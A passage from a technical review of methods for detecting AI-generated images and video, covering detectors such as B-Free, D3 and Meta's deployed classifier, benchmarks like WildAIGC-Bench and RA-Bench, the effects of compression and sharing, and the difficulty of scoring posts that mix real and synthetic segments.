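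3. They made further versions in which the tool replaced one object, and in some of these they restored the original background pixels. This gave six synthetic images for each photograph, some of them local edits.
4. They retrained all of DINOv2 on large crops at the original resolution, since resizing can erase faint traces.

The paper also tests simpler ways of pairing images. Balanced accuracy averaged 62% when a generator drew each synthetic image from a text description of the photograph, and 81% when it regenerated the photograph itself. Adding the edited versions and other variations raised this to 96%. The text-based version ranked images well, with an AUC of 93.5%, but the standard threshold of 0.5 was wrong for the new images. Someone checking posts of unknown origin has no labelled examples for adjusting the threshold, so accuracy at a fixed threshold matters in practice.

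On the same images, the best of 15 earlier detectors averaged 76%. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on future generators that work very differently from Stable Diffusion, because all its synthetic training images came from that model.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, so a user can upload a picture to a general model such as Gemini and ask whether it is real. Researchers have also trained specialist versions on labelled examples, which often include written explanations of the visual flaws.

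Vision-language models can use knowledge of real places and events, which the other families of detectors ignore. Yu and colleagues showed several of these models a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi flagged it, citing the real sign's survival of the January 2025 wildfires as well as irregular letters and flames in the picture. GPT accepted the same image because the lighting and terrain looked consistent. Gemini rejected a picture of a flooded Disney World partly because the layout did not match the actual park.

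World knowledge helps when an image contradicts a known fact. It helps much less with a plausible picture of an unknown street, and it could mislead a model about a real but surprising event that happened after its training ended.

The explanations also need checking. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that engineers at Meta trained to give reasons for its verdicts. The model sometimes described flaws that were not there, such as "unnatural textures" in a normal part of the picture. The reported error rate for explanations of still images was below 5%, but an explanation counted as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid.

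### Meta's deployed detector

The same paper describes a detector that Meta has used on live posts. It combines a vision model of 300 million parameters with a language model of 3 billion, and is small enough to run on millions of posts a day. The detector receives the picture, the post's text, any words visible in the image and, for videos, a transcript.

Yang and colleagues labelled the model's training posts mostly automatically. They counted a post as AI-generated if its text or comments contained a term such as "ai-generated" or "Midjourney", or if an earlier version of the model assigned it an AI-related keyword or hashtag. They counted all other posts as not AI-generated. They then grouped similar posts by their embeddings and kept the largest groups that people had confirmed, which gave them 30,000 AI posts and 170,000 others.

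A model trained on such data can succeed by searching the text for the same keywords. To make the model learn from the picture instead, the team randomly removed 90% of the text during training. Without this step, precision was 0.956 but recall was only 0.500. The model was very reliable when the text contained a clue, but it missed half of the AI posts overall.

With the text removed, precision was 88.6% and recall was 85.3% on internal test data. The model did best on Threads, where it caught 92% of the AI posts and 93% of its flags were correct. Recall was 84% on Instagram and 82% on Facebook, with precision of 88% to 89% on both.

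The team labelled the test data with the same keyword rule as the training data. This rule is more likely to identify an AI post if its author admits to using AI or commenters have noticed it. If a page presents a synthetic picture as a news photograph and nobody objects, the rule would probably label the post "not AI". Flagging that post would then count as a false positive, and missing it would count as a correct answer. The recall of 0.853 therefore applies mainly to AI posts that someone had already identified, and recall on deceptive posts could be much lower. The precision holds only for the test set's mix of AI and other posts.

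Yang and colleagues also tested the model on Chameleon, a public collection of realistic AI images. The model reached 86% accuracy, compared with 63% for the best of ten older detectors. Chameleon's labels come from outside Meta, but the test shares the bias towards openly synthetic work because the AI images come from websites where people publish digital and AI art.

The model's known errors result from its design. It wrongly flags some human-made posts that merely discuss AI tools. It also misses synthetic material in screenshots of documents, which were rare in its training data, and in large pictures where only a small region is AI-generated.

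Meta ran the detector on every post with more than 500 views and added up the results for each creator. This makes a single wrong verdict less important, although false flags would still accumulate for a creator whose style regularly triggers them. The company then demoted creators with an excessive share of AI posts in the feeds of new and infrequent users, but exempted creators with high engagement. In a six-week controlled trial, the demotion increased the number of posts infrequent users viewed by 0.21% and young adults' sessions by 0.22%. These figures measure use of the platforms, not how many creators Meta demoted by mistake. The paper does not describe using the detector to apply AI labels.

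### WildAIGC-Bench

WildAIGC-Bench, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, is a better test of detectors on deceptive images, because people had circulated its images as evidence. Language models regularly searched news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for candidate images and gave them provisional labels, which human reviewers then checked. The team chose the images without an AI-image detector, since using one would have favoured images that detectors already catch.

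The 600 AI images, which include local edits, come from 487 web pages on 162 sites. The 638 genuine photographs show similar subjects, such as politics, conflict and sport, and come from 89 pages on 34 sites. The researchers tested 24 detectors: ten visual ones from the families described above, six specialist multimodal models and eight general ones. The figures below are averages for each family.

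| Family | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Best detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Visual detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% | B-Free, 67% |
| Forensic specialists | 39% | 18% | 60% | UniGenDet, 68% |
| General multimodal models | 52% | 6% | 73% | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 79% |

General models did best on both kinds of image even though they weren't trained specifically for this task. They have only recently become this good. Yang and colleagues report that the best of seven older models, including GPT-4o, was only 58% accurate on a different test when simply given the question, while small models reached about 95% or more after training on similar images. Those specialist skills transferred poorly to WildAIGC-Bench. The general models may also have had an advantage there, because their training data could have included some of the images or the fact-checks about them.

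Of the 600 AI images, 222 (37%) were misclassified as real by at least three quarters of the 24 detectors. For 96 images, this was true of at least three quarters of the detectors in each of the three families. These included both edited photographs and completely generated scenes, such as an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper. Edits were particularly difficult to detect when most of the original photograph remained. Cropping away the surrounding post reduced the recall of most general models.

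A detector's published accuracy may not hold on other images. The clearest example is PE-518, which Yu and colleagues trained themselves using the Perception Encoder, a vision model that Meta's detector also builds on. Its balanced accuracy averaged 95% on eight other collections, the highest of the ten visual detectors, but was only 61% on WildAIGC-Bench. The decline came entirely from missed AI images: recall fell from an average of 93% to 23%, while the false-positive rate was slightly lower on WildAIGC-Bench, at 1.7%. AUC fell from 99% to 57%, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

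Several differences between the collections probably contributed to the gap. Some of the eight consist of files taken directly from generators. Others contain images from accounts and communities that openly share AI work. These images are often showcases of what a generator can do and look less like everyday photographs. PE-518 had also been trained on a separate part of one of the eight, and scored 99% on the rest of that collection. WildAIGC-Bench has more realistic scenes, small edits and images degraded by sharing. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to this combination, but did not measure how much each factor contributed.

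PE-518 would probably score higher than 61% on an ordinary sample of AI posts from social media. An image usually gets a fact-check because it seemed believable enough to mislead people, so the collection contains few of the obvious AI pictures that fill many feeds. For the images that a fact-checker has to judge, 61% is the more realistic guide. The collection also represents its sources unevenly. Lead Stories alone supplied 131 of the AI images, and ABC in Australia and ABC News in the United States supplied 378 of the photographs.

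### Newer generators, compression and recapture

Detectors also become less accurate as generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three multimodal models on about 21,700 images from X posts with Community Notes. The researchers labelled half as AI-generated, and the other half were genuine photographs with false captions, matched by year. Overall accuracy ranged from 58% to 70%.

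Recall declined for all six detectors between early 2023 and late 2025. RINE's fell from 75% to 39%, B-Free's from 71% to 42%, and Gemma 3's, a general model from Google, from 82% to 62%. The detectors missed more of the new AI images, but the rate at which they wrongly flagged real photographs changed little.

Better generators are the most likely cause, since the researchers used each detector as released. The multimodal models may also have seen some of the older images in training, which would make their early scores too high. Note writers may have become better at recognising difficult AI images, which would have made later posts harder to begin with. According to Cao and colleagues, the training data is also narrow because researchers usually generate images with ordinary prompts and default settings, which cover only a small part of what even a single generator can produce.

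Even an image from a familiar generator can become harder to detect as people share it. To measure this, Guillaro and colleagues collected 1,400 real and synthetic viral images, including several copies of the same picture. Detection accuracy fell within a day of the first post. Most of the older detectors then stayed below 70%, while the B-Free detector averaged about 92%.

Detection also depends on the type of processing an image has undergone. In the GPT-Image-2 test, JPEG compression nearly eliminated NPR's recall, shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels caused a moderate loss, and blurring had almost no effect. These results apply to one detector and one level of each operation. Recapture, in which someone photographs a screen or a print, can be even more damaging because it replaces every original pixel with a new camera measurement. B-Free caught 48% of the AI images in RRDataset,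 which combines recaptured images with others that have passed through platforms or screenshots.

B-Free appears in both large studies of circulating images, so its results show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test images | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthbuster: uncompressed files | 94% | 0.3% | 97% |
| WildRF: images from Reddit, Facebook and X | 93% | 8% | 93% |
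| RRDataset: shared, screenshotted or recaptured | 48% | 4% | 72% |
| WildAIGC-Bench: images circulated as evidence | 36% | 3% | 67% |
| X posts with Community Notes, 2023–2025 | 53% | 28% | 62% |

The first four rows come from Yu and colleagues and the last from Chrysidis and colleagues. The collections differ in content as well as processing, so the 25-point difference between the first and third rows does not reflect only sharing and recapture.

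False-positive rates matter just as much in practice. B-Free wrongly flagged 3% of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench but 28% of those from X. Labelling errors explain only part of this difference. Chrysidis and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with 92% of the "miscaptioned" labels for images. Even if the remaining 8% were all AI images that B-Free had correctly flagged, it would still have flagged more than a fifth of the genuine ones. The more likely reason is that WildAIGC-Bench's photographs come mostly from news organisations, while photographs on X have often gone through screenshots, added text and repeated compression. Someone checking reposted images is therefore likely to get more false alarms than a test on press photographs would suggest.

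### Whether combining detectors helps

Visual detectors and multimodal models rely on partly different evidence, so one can catch what the other misses. In one example from Chrysidis and colleagues, all three specialised detectors missed a clean synthetic picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, but the multimodal models flagged it, perhaps because the scene was so unlikely. The reverse happened with a supposed picture of former President Biden, which showed a plausible scene but may have contained faint traces of the generator.

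The simplest combination flags an image if either of two detectors does. This can increase both recall and false positives, but can't reduce either. Yu and colleagues tried every pairing across their three families of detectors. Adding a visual detector to a general model raised recall by a median of 9.4 points and the false-positive rate by 9.0 points, and balanced accuracy improved in 35 of 80 pairings. Visual detectors helped specialist models more often, in 44 of 60 pairings.

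The best candidates for such a pairing are two detectors that each wrongly flag few photographs. Gemini missed 240 of the 600 AI images in WildAIGC-Bench, and B-Free caught 79 of those 240. Together they would catch 439, or 73%, compared with 60% for Gemini alone. Gemini wrongly flagged 10 of the 638 photographs and B-Free 20, so the pair would wrongly flag at most 30. Balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, up from 79% for Gemini alone. FakeVLM would pair poorly with Gemini because it wrongly flags half of the photographs. Even if those two caught every AI image, their balanced accuracy could not exceed 75%.

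The advantage of pairing Gemini with B-Free may not carry over to other material. B-Free alone has a false-positive rate of 28% on the photographs from X, so the pair's rate there would be at least 28%. Users therefore need to choose a combination by testing it on images similar to those they will check, and then measure its performance on a separate set.

Requiring both detectors to flag an image makes more sense for a public accusation. Gemini and B-Free both flagged 139 of the AI images, a recall of only 23%, and could both have wrongly flagged at most 10 photographs, or 1.6%. Agreement that an image is real deserves much less confidence, since detectors often miss the same AI images, as two of them did with the picture of President Trump kissing an aide.

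## Detecting synthetic video

A video is a series of still images, so a checker can run an image detector on individual frames and average the scores. This ignores the sound and how the picture changes from one frame to the next. Detectors designed for video use both.

### What motion and sound add

Many video detectors measure how much the picture changes between frames, and how evenly. Others check whether a hand, a shop sign or a parked car keeps its shape and texture as the camera moves. According to *MTOR* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the detector DeCoF relies mainly on inconsistencies between frames and gives less weight to flaws within single frames, because those flaws differ between generators.

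Physical plausibility is harder to measure. A person may notice that a car passes through a fence, and a multimodal language model can sometimes describe such an error. The detector NSG-VD treats the changing picture as a flow that should obey a conservation law, and compares the resulting statistics with those of real videos.

A soundtrack that doesn't match the picture can help identify a synthetic video. Older generators produced silent clips, so someone had to add the sound separately. *MVAD* (2025), a collection of synthetic videos with sound, notes that Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 generate matching audio themselves, including lip-synchronised dialogue in Sora 2's case. Mismatches are therefore less common than they were, but the soundtrack can still contain useful evidence. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used close-up clips of cutting, tapping and brushing,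 in which every contact should produce the right noise at the right moment. Multimodal models detected more of the synthetic clips when given the sound, but even the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, was right about 71% of the time, compared with 87.5% for human viewers.

Early video forensics dealt mostly with faces. According to Jia and colleagues, it tracked blinking, head movement and where software had blended in a new face. These cues cover little of a clip in which a model has also generated the street, the crowd and the camera movement. *MTOR* includes a test of four face-oriented detectors on GenVideo, a collection of whole-scene clips. Their average AUCs ranged from 60% to 87%, while D3, a detector designed for whole scenes, reached 92%. The two large benchmarks of 2026, Reality Perception Gap and RA-Bench, also concern whole scenes, and neither measures how well detectors find face swaps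 or altered lip movements.

### D3 and unusually regular change

D3 stands for "detection by difference of differences". Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, designed it to work without any training on synthetic videos. It has five steps:

1. Take up to two seconds of the clip and sample eight frames per second, which gives at most about 16 frames.
2. Convert each frame into an embedding with a pretrained vision model.
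3. Measure the distance between each embedding and the next. This shows how fast the picture is changing.
4. Subtract each distance from the one that follows. This shows how much the speed of change itself varies, like acceleration.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of these differences, a measure of how widely they spread. A low value suggests a synthetic clip.

In an invented example, the distances between six consecutive frames of a genuine clip are 4, 7, 3, 8 and 5 units. The differences between these distances are +3, −4, +5 and −3, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. In a synthetic clip, the distances might be 5, 6, 7, 7 and 6, so the differences are +1, +1, 0 and −1, with a standard deviation of about 1. The synthetic clip moves more on average, but more evenly.

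Zheng and colleagues explain the regularity by noting that many things abruptly change the speed of movement in a real scene: the person holding the camera shifts their weight, a gust catches a coat, or someone stumbles. A generator has learned which frames usually follow one another, so its output tends towards smooth, typical motion.

Two later studies found similar regularity by other measures. *MTOR* used GenVideo to compare whole neighbouring frames, small regions of neighbouring frames, and each frame with the rest of its clip. In all three comparisons, synthetic clips were more consistent and varied less. *CMTA* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to caption every frame and measured how well each caption matched its frame. The match fluctuated in genuine videos but stayed unusually stable in synthetic ones, perhaps because a single prompt governed the whole clip. Both studies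 support D3 but are not fully independent of it, since the three papers share an author and use many of the same test collections.

The second subtraction improves detection. When Zheng and colleagues used only the distances from step 3, AUC was 93% on GenVideo and 85% on another collection, EvalCrafter, compared with 98% on both for the full method. But only some generators produce regular motion, and no physical law requires it. D3 did poorly on clips from Text2Video-Zero, an older generator whose frames fit together so badly that the change between them is chaotic. A newer generator could also learn to imitate the irregularity of real footage. Real footage of a quiet street, shot from a tripod, may change evenly enough to be mistaken for synthetic video.

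### Frame sampling and its cost

A 30-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 900 frames, and most detectors process only a few of them. *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (2026), a survey of video models, explains that sampling frames reduces computation in both the vision model, which encodes fewer frames, and the language model, which processes less visual input. The detector in *MTOR* uses eight frames per video, regardless of the video's length.

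D3 is fast enough for large-scale screening. It processed 1,000 clips in 56 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so a million would take about 16 hours. AIGVDet, a detector that first calculates how pixels move between frames, took 574 seconds per 1,000 clips, or nearly a week for a million.

A program can also choose the most informative frames instead of taking them at equal intervals. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) reports that selecting key frames raised a detector's accuracy by 0.8 points over using the full video, and cut each round of training from 6 minutes 17 seconds to 4 minutes 25 seconds. But selecting frames can be slow. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) timed several methods on eight videos. Equal spacing took less than a thousandth of a second per video, while the slowest method,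 which matches frames to a question about the video, took 12 seconds. That is about 200 times as long as D3's whole analysis, although the hardware and the videos differed.

Sampling also means that a negative result doesn't rule out synthetic footage elsewhere in the video. Eight frames spread over a one-minute clip are more than seven seconds apart, so a short synthetic insert could fall between them. D3 examines two seconds at most and would miss anything outside that window.

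### The Reality Perception Gap benchmark

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors in November 2026 on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited. Three current generators, Wan 2.2, Hunyuan 1.5 and LTX-2, animated the first frames of genuine clips. Other tools replaced a person, changed the lighting or extended the footage. None of the clips came from closed commercial generators such as Veo. Just over half of the source footage shows crime, disasters, surveillance or war.

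Some of the genuine clips have camera artefacts that can resemble a generator's errors: shifting focus, coloured fringes along edges, skewed shapes in fast movement, and grain in poor light. The researchers also simulated reposting by re-encoding every clip one to 20 times, with settings measured from uploads to six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp, Instagram and X. They left out the sound, and they removed metadata and matched the lengths of genuine and synthetic clips so that a detector could not rely on either.

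The table gives results by detector type. Recall is measured with each detector's threshold set to flag only one genuine clip in 100. A detector that scored clips at random would catch 1% of the AI clips.

| Type of detector | AUC | Best recall at 1% false positives | Typical errors at the supplied threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pixel and frequency traces (4) | 49–64% | 14% (WaveRep) | WaveRep missed 88% of AI clips; FIRE flagged every clip |
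| Pretrained image features (3) | 49–57% | 2% (GenD) | All three missed about 96% of AI clips or more |
| Change over time (4) | 46–69% | 1% (D3) | Three of the four flagged 44–68% of genuine clips |
| Multimodal language models (7) | 50–65% | 11% (Skyra-RL) | Six of the seven caught only 9–28% of AI clips |

D3 had the highest AUC of all 18 detectors, yet at the strict threshold it did little better than chance. Its scores separate AI clips from genuine ones somewhat on average, but too many of the clips it ranks as most suspicious are genuine. At its supplied threshold, it caught 74% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine ones. WaveRep would be the better choice for a public accusation, although it would still miss about six in seven AI clips.

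Liu and colleagues then separated the effect of compression from that of new generators and subjects. WaveRep's AUC was 98% on an older benchmark and 93% on the new clips before compression, but it fell almost to 50% within five re-encodings. Compression had erased the fine traces that WaveRep relies on and left similar patterns in genuine and synthetic clips. Skyra-RL, a multimodal model, lost more on the new clips than from compression. Its AUC dropped from 74% to 63% before any compression, and re-encoding lowered it by only about 6 points more. D3 stayed near 69% throughout. Finding an earlier copy of a clip would therefore help a checker who uses WaveRep much more than one who uses D3.

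Camera artefacts caused false alarms, mainly in detectors that rely on motion or camera traces. D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine clips with these artefacts than on other genuine clips, and the rates for SPLIT and VideoFACT were about 20 points higher. D3's result is surprising because grain and shifting focus seem likely to make change less regular. Perhaps blur hides small movements from the vision model.

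Multimodal models made the opposite error on footage of war, crime, accidents and disasters, missing more AI clips than they did on other subjects. Ivy-xDetector's recall, the share of AI clips it caught, was only about a third of its recall on other subjects, and Skyra-RL's fell by 13 points. Genuine footage of such events is often blurred and chaotic, so a synthetic clip with the same flaws looks plausible. Someone checking phone footage from a war may therefore get false alarms from one type of detector and misses from another.

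People did no better on a subset of 22 clips. The 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists who watched them were right 55% of the time and mistook about a third of the genuine clips for AI-generated ones.

### RA-Bench and crisis footage

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) presents RA-Bench, which starts from 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters, political events and similar subjects. Nine generators, five of them closed commercial services, received the first frame of each clip and a description of what followed. They produced 16,056 synthetic clips, fewer than nine per genuine clip because some commercial services refused requests. The clips again had no sound.

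The method imitates a realistic deception, in which someone uses a still from a real event to generate a video of things that never happened. It also pairs every synthetic clip with a genuine one in the same setting, so recognising the subject doesn't help a detector tell them apart.

Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests, but on RA-Bench their average AUC ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. Liang and colleagues tested whether the detectors were missing brief errors because they sampled evenly spaced frames. They gave five of the detectors four evenly spaced frames and four from around the moment of greatest change. Average AUC rose by only one point, so frame selection explains little of the failure.

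General multimodal models did somewhat better. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview was the best of the ten tested, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Its results ranged from 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 74.5% on clips from LTX. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the genuine clips, but it detected fewer than 5% of the synthetic ones.

Human review would not fill this gap reliably. Twenty reviewers judged 60% of the synthetic clips and 23% of the genuine ones to be generated. They identified only 41% of the clips made with Seedance 2.0. The clips that misled reviewers were also harder for Gemini, which detected 34% of the 633 synthetic clips that five reviewers in a row had accepted as real, compared with 50% of synthetic clips from a similar mix of generators.

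### Why detectors drift towards "real"

To simulate sharing, Liang and colleagues applied the same four operations to 150 of the genuine clips and their synthetic counterparts. They converted the clips to another video format and back (transcoding), halved their width and height, reduced them to eight frames per second, and added a news badge.

The effect was greatest on multimodal models fine-tuned to detect synthetic video. The test covered two versions of Skyra, each with two prompts, and BusterX++. Their average recall was 46% on the original clips and 30% after transcoding. It was 8% after transcoding and shrinking, 14% after transcoding and adding the news badge, and 1.4% after all four operations.

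Several causes seem to contribute. Transcoding and shrinking remove visual evidence, and a model that finds no clear flaw tends to label the video real. BusterX++ did so even with the original clips, detecting fewer than 10% of the synthetic ones from each generator. The badge leaves the scene intact, so it works differently. Perhaps the models associate news graphics with genuine broadcasts.

The lower frame rate exposed Skyra's reliance on frame times as a shortcut. Its standard prompt includes the time of each sampled frame, and in its training data, clips that ended at exactly five seconds came disproportionately from one class. When Liang and colleagues had Wan 2.2 generate clips of about five seconds instead of varying lengths, the recall of one version of Skyra rose from 34% to 96%. They then replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. The advantage for five-second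 clips almost disappeared, and balanced accuracy across RA-Bench fell from 68.5% to 54%. Reducing the frame rate changes the times in the prompt, and it lowered balanced accuracy by about 12 points for the versions of Skyra that used times and about 3 for those that used frame numbers.

A platform that monitored only false alarms could mistake this drift for an improvement. The published averages imply that the fine-tuned models' false-positive rate fell from about 27% on the original clips to 7% after all four operations. In a set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them synthetic, that would reduce false alarms from 243 to about 65, and far fewer photographers and witnesses would complain. But the number of synthetic posts caught would fall from 46 to one or two. Precision would also drop, from 16% to about 2%, because correct flags would fall by a larger proportion than false ones.

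### Why rankings change between tests

The performance of conventional detectors changed in different directions after the four sharing operations. ForgeLens's AUC fell from 62% to 36%, while DeCoF's rose from 60% to 62%. The ranking of the seven detectors before sharing was almost unrelated to their ranking afterwards.

The September 2026 review by Jia and colleagues found the same instability across other benchmarks. On GVF, image detectors averaged between 35% and 54% accuracy without retraining, and the best reached only 63% to 67% after retraining on one generator. DeCoF, by contrast, reported 86% to 96% on clips from five well-known generators, including Sora, Veo and Kling. Without special training, versions of the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL caught 22% to 23% of synthetic videos on the hard part of AEGIS. Fine-tuning one version raised its macro-F1, a score that combines precision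 and recall for both classes, from 0.43 to 0.82 on material similar to its training data, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 on the hard part.

Detectors can rank differently depending on which generator made the video. On AIGVDBench, which covers 31 generators and more than 440,000 videos, the detector I3D had an AUC of 89% on clips generated from a still image, compared with 75.5% for TimeSformer. On clips from closed commercial generators, I3D fell to 61% and TimeSformer rose to 86.5%.

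Clip length can also make one detector look far better than another. On Wan 2.2 clips of varying length, Gemini had a balanced accuracy of 63% and one version of Skyra had 61%. When all the clips were about five seconds long, Gemini scored 66% and Skyra 92%.

D3's results differ even more:

| Test | D3's AUC |
|---|---:|
| GenVideo, as reported by Zheng and colleagues | 98% |
| GenVideo, rerun for *MTOR* | 92% |
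| Reality Perception Gap | 69% |
| RA-Bench, four open generators | 54% |
| RA-Bench, five closed generators | 35% |

On the closed generators, D3 usually rated the genuine clip as more suspicious than the synthetic one. D3's performance also depended on the generator's inputs. With the same descriptions, its AUC on Wan 2.2 was 20% when the generator received only text, 55% when it also received the first frame, and 30% when it received the first and last frames.

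The genuine videos probably explain part of this. D3 can only succeed if genuine videos change less regularly than synthetic ones. Government and other public institutions were the largest group of sources for RA-Bench, and their footage may include many steady, professionally filmed shots. The same synthetic clips might look much more regular when compared with shaky phone videos.

Some detectors judge a video by comparing it with genuine ones. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues, 2026) presents STALL, which measures how typical a clip's frames and transitions are compared with a reference collection of real videos. In the paper's own tests, STALL outperformed D3 on most generators. In the *MTOR* rerun, D3 was ahead by 92% to 79% on GenVideo and by 69% to 52% on Reality Perception Gap. A newsroom choosing between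 them would need to test both on the kind of genuine footage it receives, including shaky phone clips and footage from fixed security cameras.

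## Posts that mix real and synthetic material

Late in 2025, users on X and Facebook shared a video billed as new footage of Israeli missiles hitting Iranian bases during the war that June. It contained four clips of explosions. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact consulted two digital forensics specialists, Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid, who both judged that the first, second and fourth clips were probably AI-generated and that the third was probably real.

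A detector that gives one verdict per file can't label this video correctly, because "synthetic" would discredit what seems to be a genuine recording of an attack and "genuine" would endorse three fabrications. Full Fact rated the claim "partly false", which is accurate but doesn't identify which part viewers should believe.

### Where the synthetic part lies

A compilation is the easiest mixture to separate, because the cuts show where each item begins. Lyu and Farid could therefore judge each clip separately. In the first, a door frame warped and a map board on the wall shifted as if it were breathing. In the second, a digital clock showed changing, meaningless symbols. In the fourth, a man did not react to the explosion, and Full Fact noticed headphones with only one earpiece. Neither specialist found such errors in the third clip, which Iranian state television had reportedly broadcast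 with other security-camera footage. Many copies were too grainy to show the flaws, but Full Fact found a sharper version posted on Instagram on 1 December. A checker can also separately judge each picture in a carousel, a post with several pictures that users swipe through.

A synthetic segment inside a continuous video has no obvious borders. Someone can cut a few seconds from a real recording, have a model generate a replacement that starts and ends on the original frames, and insert it in the gap. The footage before and after it is genuine, and the joins may be invisible at normal playback speed.

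In a photograph, often only one region is synthetic. WildAIGC-Bench is a collection of circulated images on which the best detector reached 79% balanced accuracy. It includes a real photograph of a Mumbai flyover with an added bus that seems to be stuck where the lanes narrow. Yu and colleagues found that 20 of their 24 detectors classified this image as real. Another image is a press photograph of Australian ministers, edited to show them in luxury-brand clothing, which 22 of the detectors classified as real.

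AI-enhanced material is harder to classify as real or synthetic, because the model may have changed every pixel of a real scene. One image in the same collection comes from low-resolution footage in which AI reconstructed clear faces and clothes. The original footage is not clear enough to confirm those details, yet 23 of the 24 detectors classified the image as real. Yu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate misses, so the counts do not measure how often detectors miss such edits in general.

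The altered part can also be the sound. In March 2025, Philippine authorities sent former president Rodrigo Duterte to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. A few days later, a Facebook user reshared a video of a crowd with the word "Netherland" across the picture. In the audio, people chanted "Duterte!" over a patriotic Tagalog song. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* explains that the footage showed an unrelated protest in Serbia and that someone had added the text and sound. Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) gives the video's length as eight seconds.

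An image detector would correctly classify every frame of that video as real. Even a perfect detector of synthetic sound might not flag the chants, because the Board did not establish that AI had produced them, and they could have come from a recording of a real rally. The post may therefore contain no synthetic material, although it misleads viewers in the same way as one with a generated soundtrack. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its High Risk label, and did not ask for the AI version of that label.

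### Why one score per post fails

Suppose a 60-second video consists of twelve five-second segments, one of them synthetic. A detector judges each segment separately, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent. These figures are invented and are generous compared with detectors' results on circulating video.

Checking one segment at random takes the least computation, but it rarely flags the video, mainly because the segment it checks is usually real. The chance of picking the synthetic one is 1/12, so the probability that the detector flags the video is 1/12 × 60% + 11/12 × 2%, or about 7%.

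Checking all twelve segments and flagging the video if any of them looks synthetic works much better. This rule misses a video only if the detector misses the synthetic segment and also passes all eleven genuine ones, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.98¹¹, or 32%. It therefore catches 68% of such videos. But it also flags 21.5% of wholly genuine videos (1 − 0.98¹²), because a false alarm on any one segment is enough. Requiring two flagged segments removes most of these false alarms, but also most of the correct flags.

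| Rule | Flags a video with one synthetic segment | Flags a wholly genuine video |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check one segment at random | 7% | 2% |
| Flag if any segment is flagged | 68% | 21.5% |
| Flag if at least two segments are flagged | 13% | 2.3% |

The 68% includes some videos that the detector got right by accident. In about 8% of the mixed videos, it misses the insert but wrongly flags a genuine segment. A test that scores only whole videos would count these as successes.

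False alarms become more likely as videos get longer. Under the same assumptions, the any-segment rule would flag 91% of genuine ten-minute videos. To keep the false alarm rate at 2% for one-minute videos, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine segment in 600. That would require a stricter threshold, which would lower its recall.

A detector that wrongly flags one segment of a video is likely to flag others, because neighbouring segments share the same camera, light and compression. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer videos than they would if errors were independent, and the share of genuine videos wrongly flagged falls somewhere between 2% and 21.5%.

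Averaging the scores has the opposite weakness. When the synthetic insert is short, the low scores of the genuine segments dilute the only evidence of it. If the detector gives the synthetic segment 0.9 and each genuine one 0.1, the average is 0.17, far below the usual threshold of 0.5. Even if the insert scored a perfect 1, the genuine segments would have to average at least 0.45 for the clip to reach the threshold. Averaging suits a clip that is synthetic throughout, because it smooths out errors on single frames.

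A test on real files shows both weaknesses. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents EVID-Bench, a set of 222 deliberately misleading videos. Some contain a swapped face, a generated segment or an altered object, and the rest are misleading edits of genuine footage. The researchers ran two image detectors, AIDE and UnivFD, on 64 frames from each video and combined the scores in different ways. The table gives the share of videos flagged.

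| Detector and rule | Videos with AI-made parts | Genuine videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIDE, average score | 4% | 0% |
| AIDE, any frame | 71% | 55% |
| UnivFD, average score | 0% | 0% |
| UnivFD, any frame | 69% | 78% |

Requiring half the frames to look synthetic gave almost the same results as averaging. When one synthetic-looking frame was enough to flag a video, UnivFD flagged genuine videos more often than videos with AI-made parts. Even a false-positive rate of 2.4% per frame would be enough to flag 78% of genuine videos under this rule, if each had 64 independent frames.

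### Finding the synthetic segment

The alternative is localisation, in which the detector returns the start and end of each suspicious interval instead of a verdict on the whole file. This makes the detector's mistakes quicker to correct, although it doesn't make the detector more accurate. If 100 of 1,000 one-minute videos each contained one synthetic segment, the any-segment rule would flag about 262 videos with the invented detector above, which is nearly four and a half hours of footage to review. The flagged segments would last only about 25 minutes. A reviewer would need to watch those segments and the seconds on either side, rather than every flagged video in full.

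A detector can locate a synthetic insert by looking for the joins. In *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026) took 100 genuine videos, had a generator continue each one from its 100th frame, and spliced the result into the original. They first trained a simple classifier to judge each frame separately. It found 22% of the synthetic frames, and only 31% of the frames it flagged were synthetic. Since 29% of all frames were synthetic, flagging frames at random would have been almost as precise.

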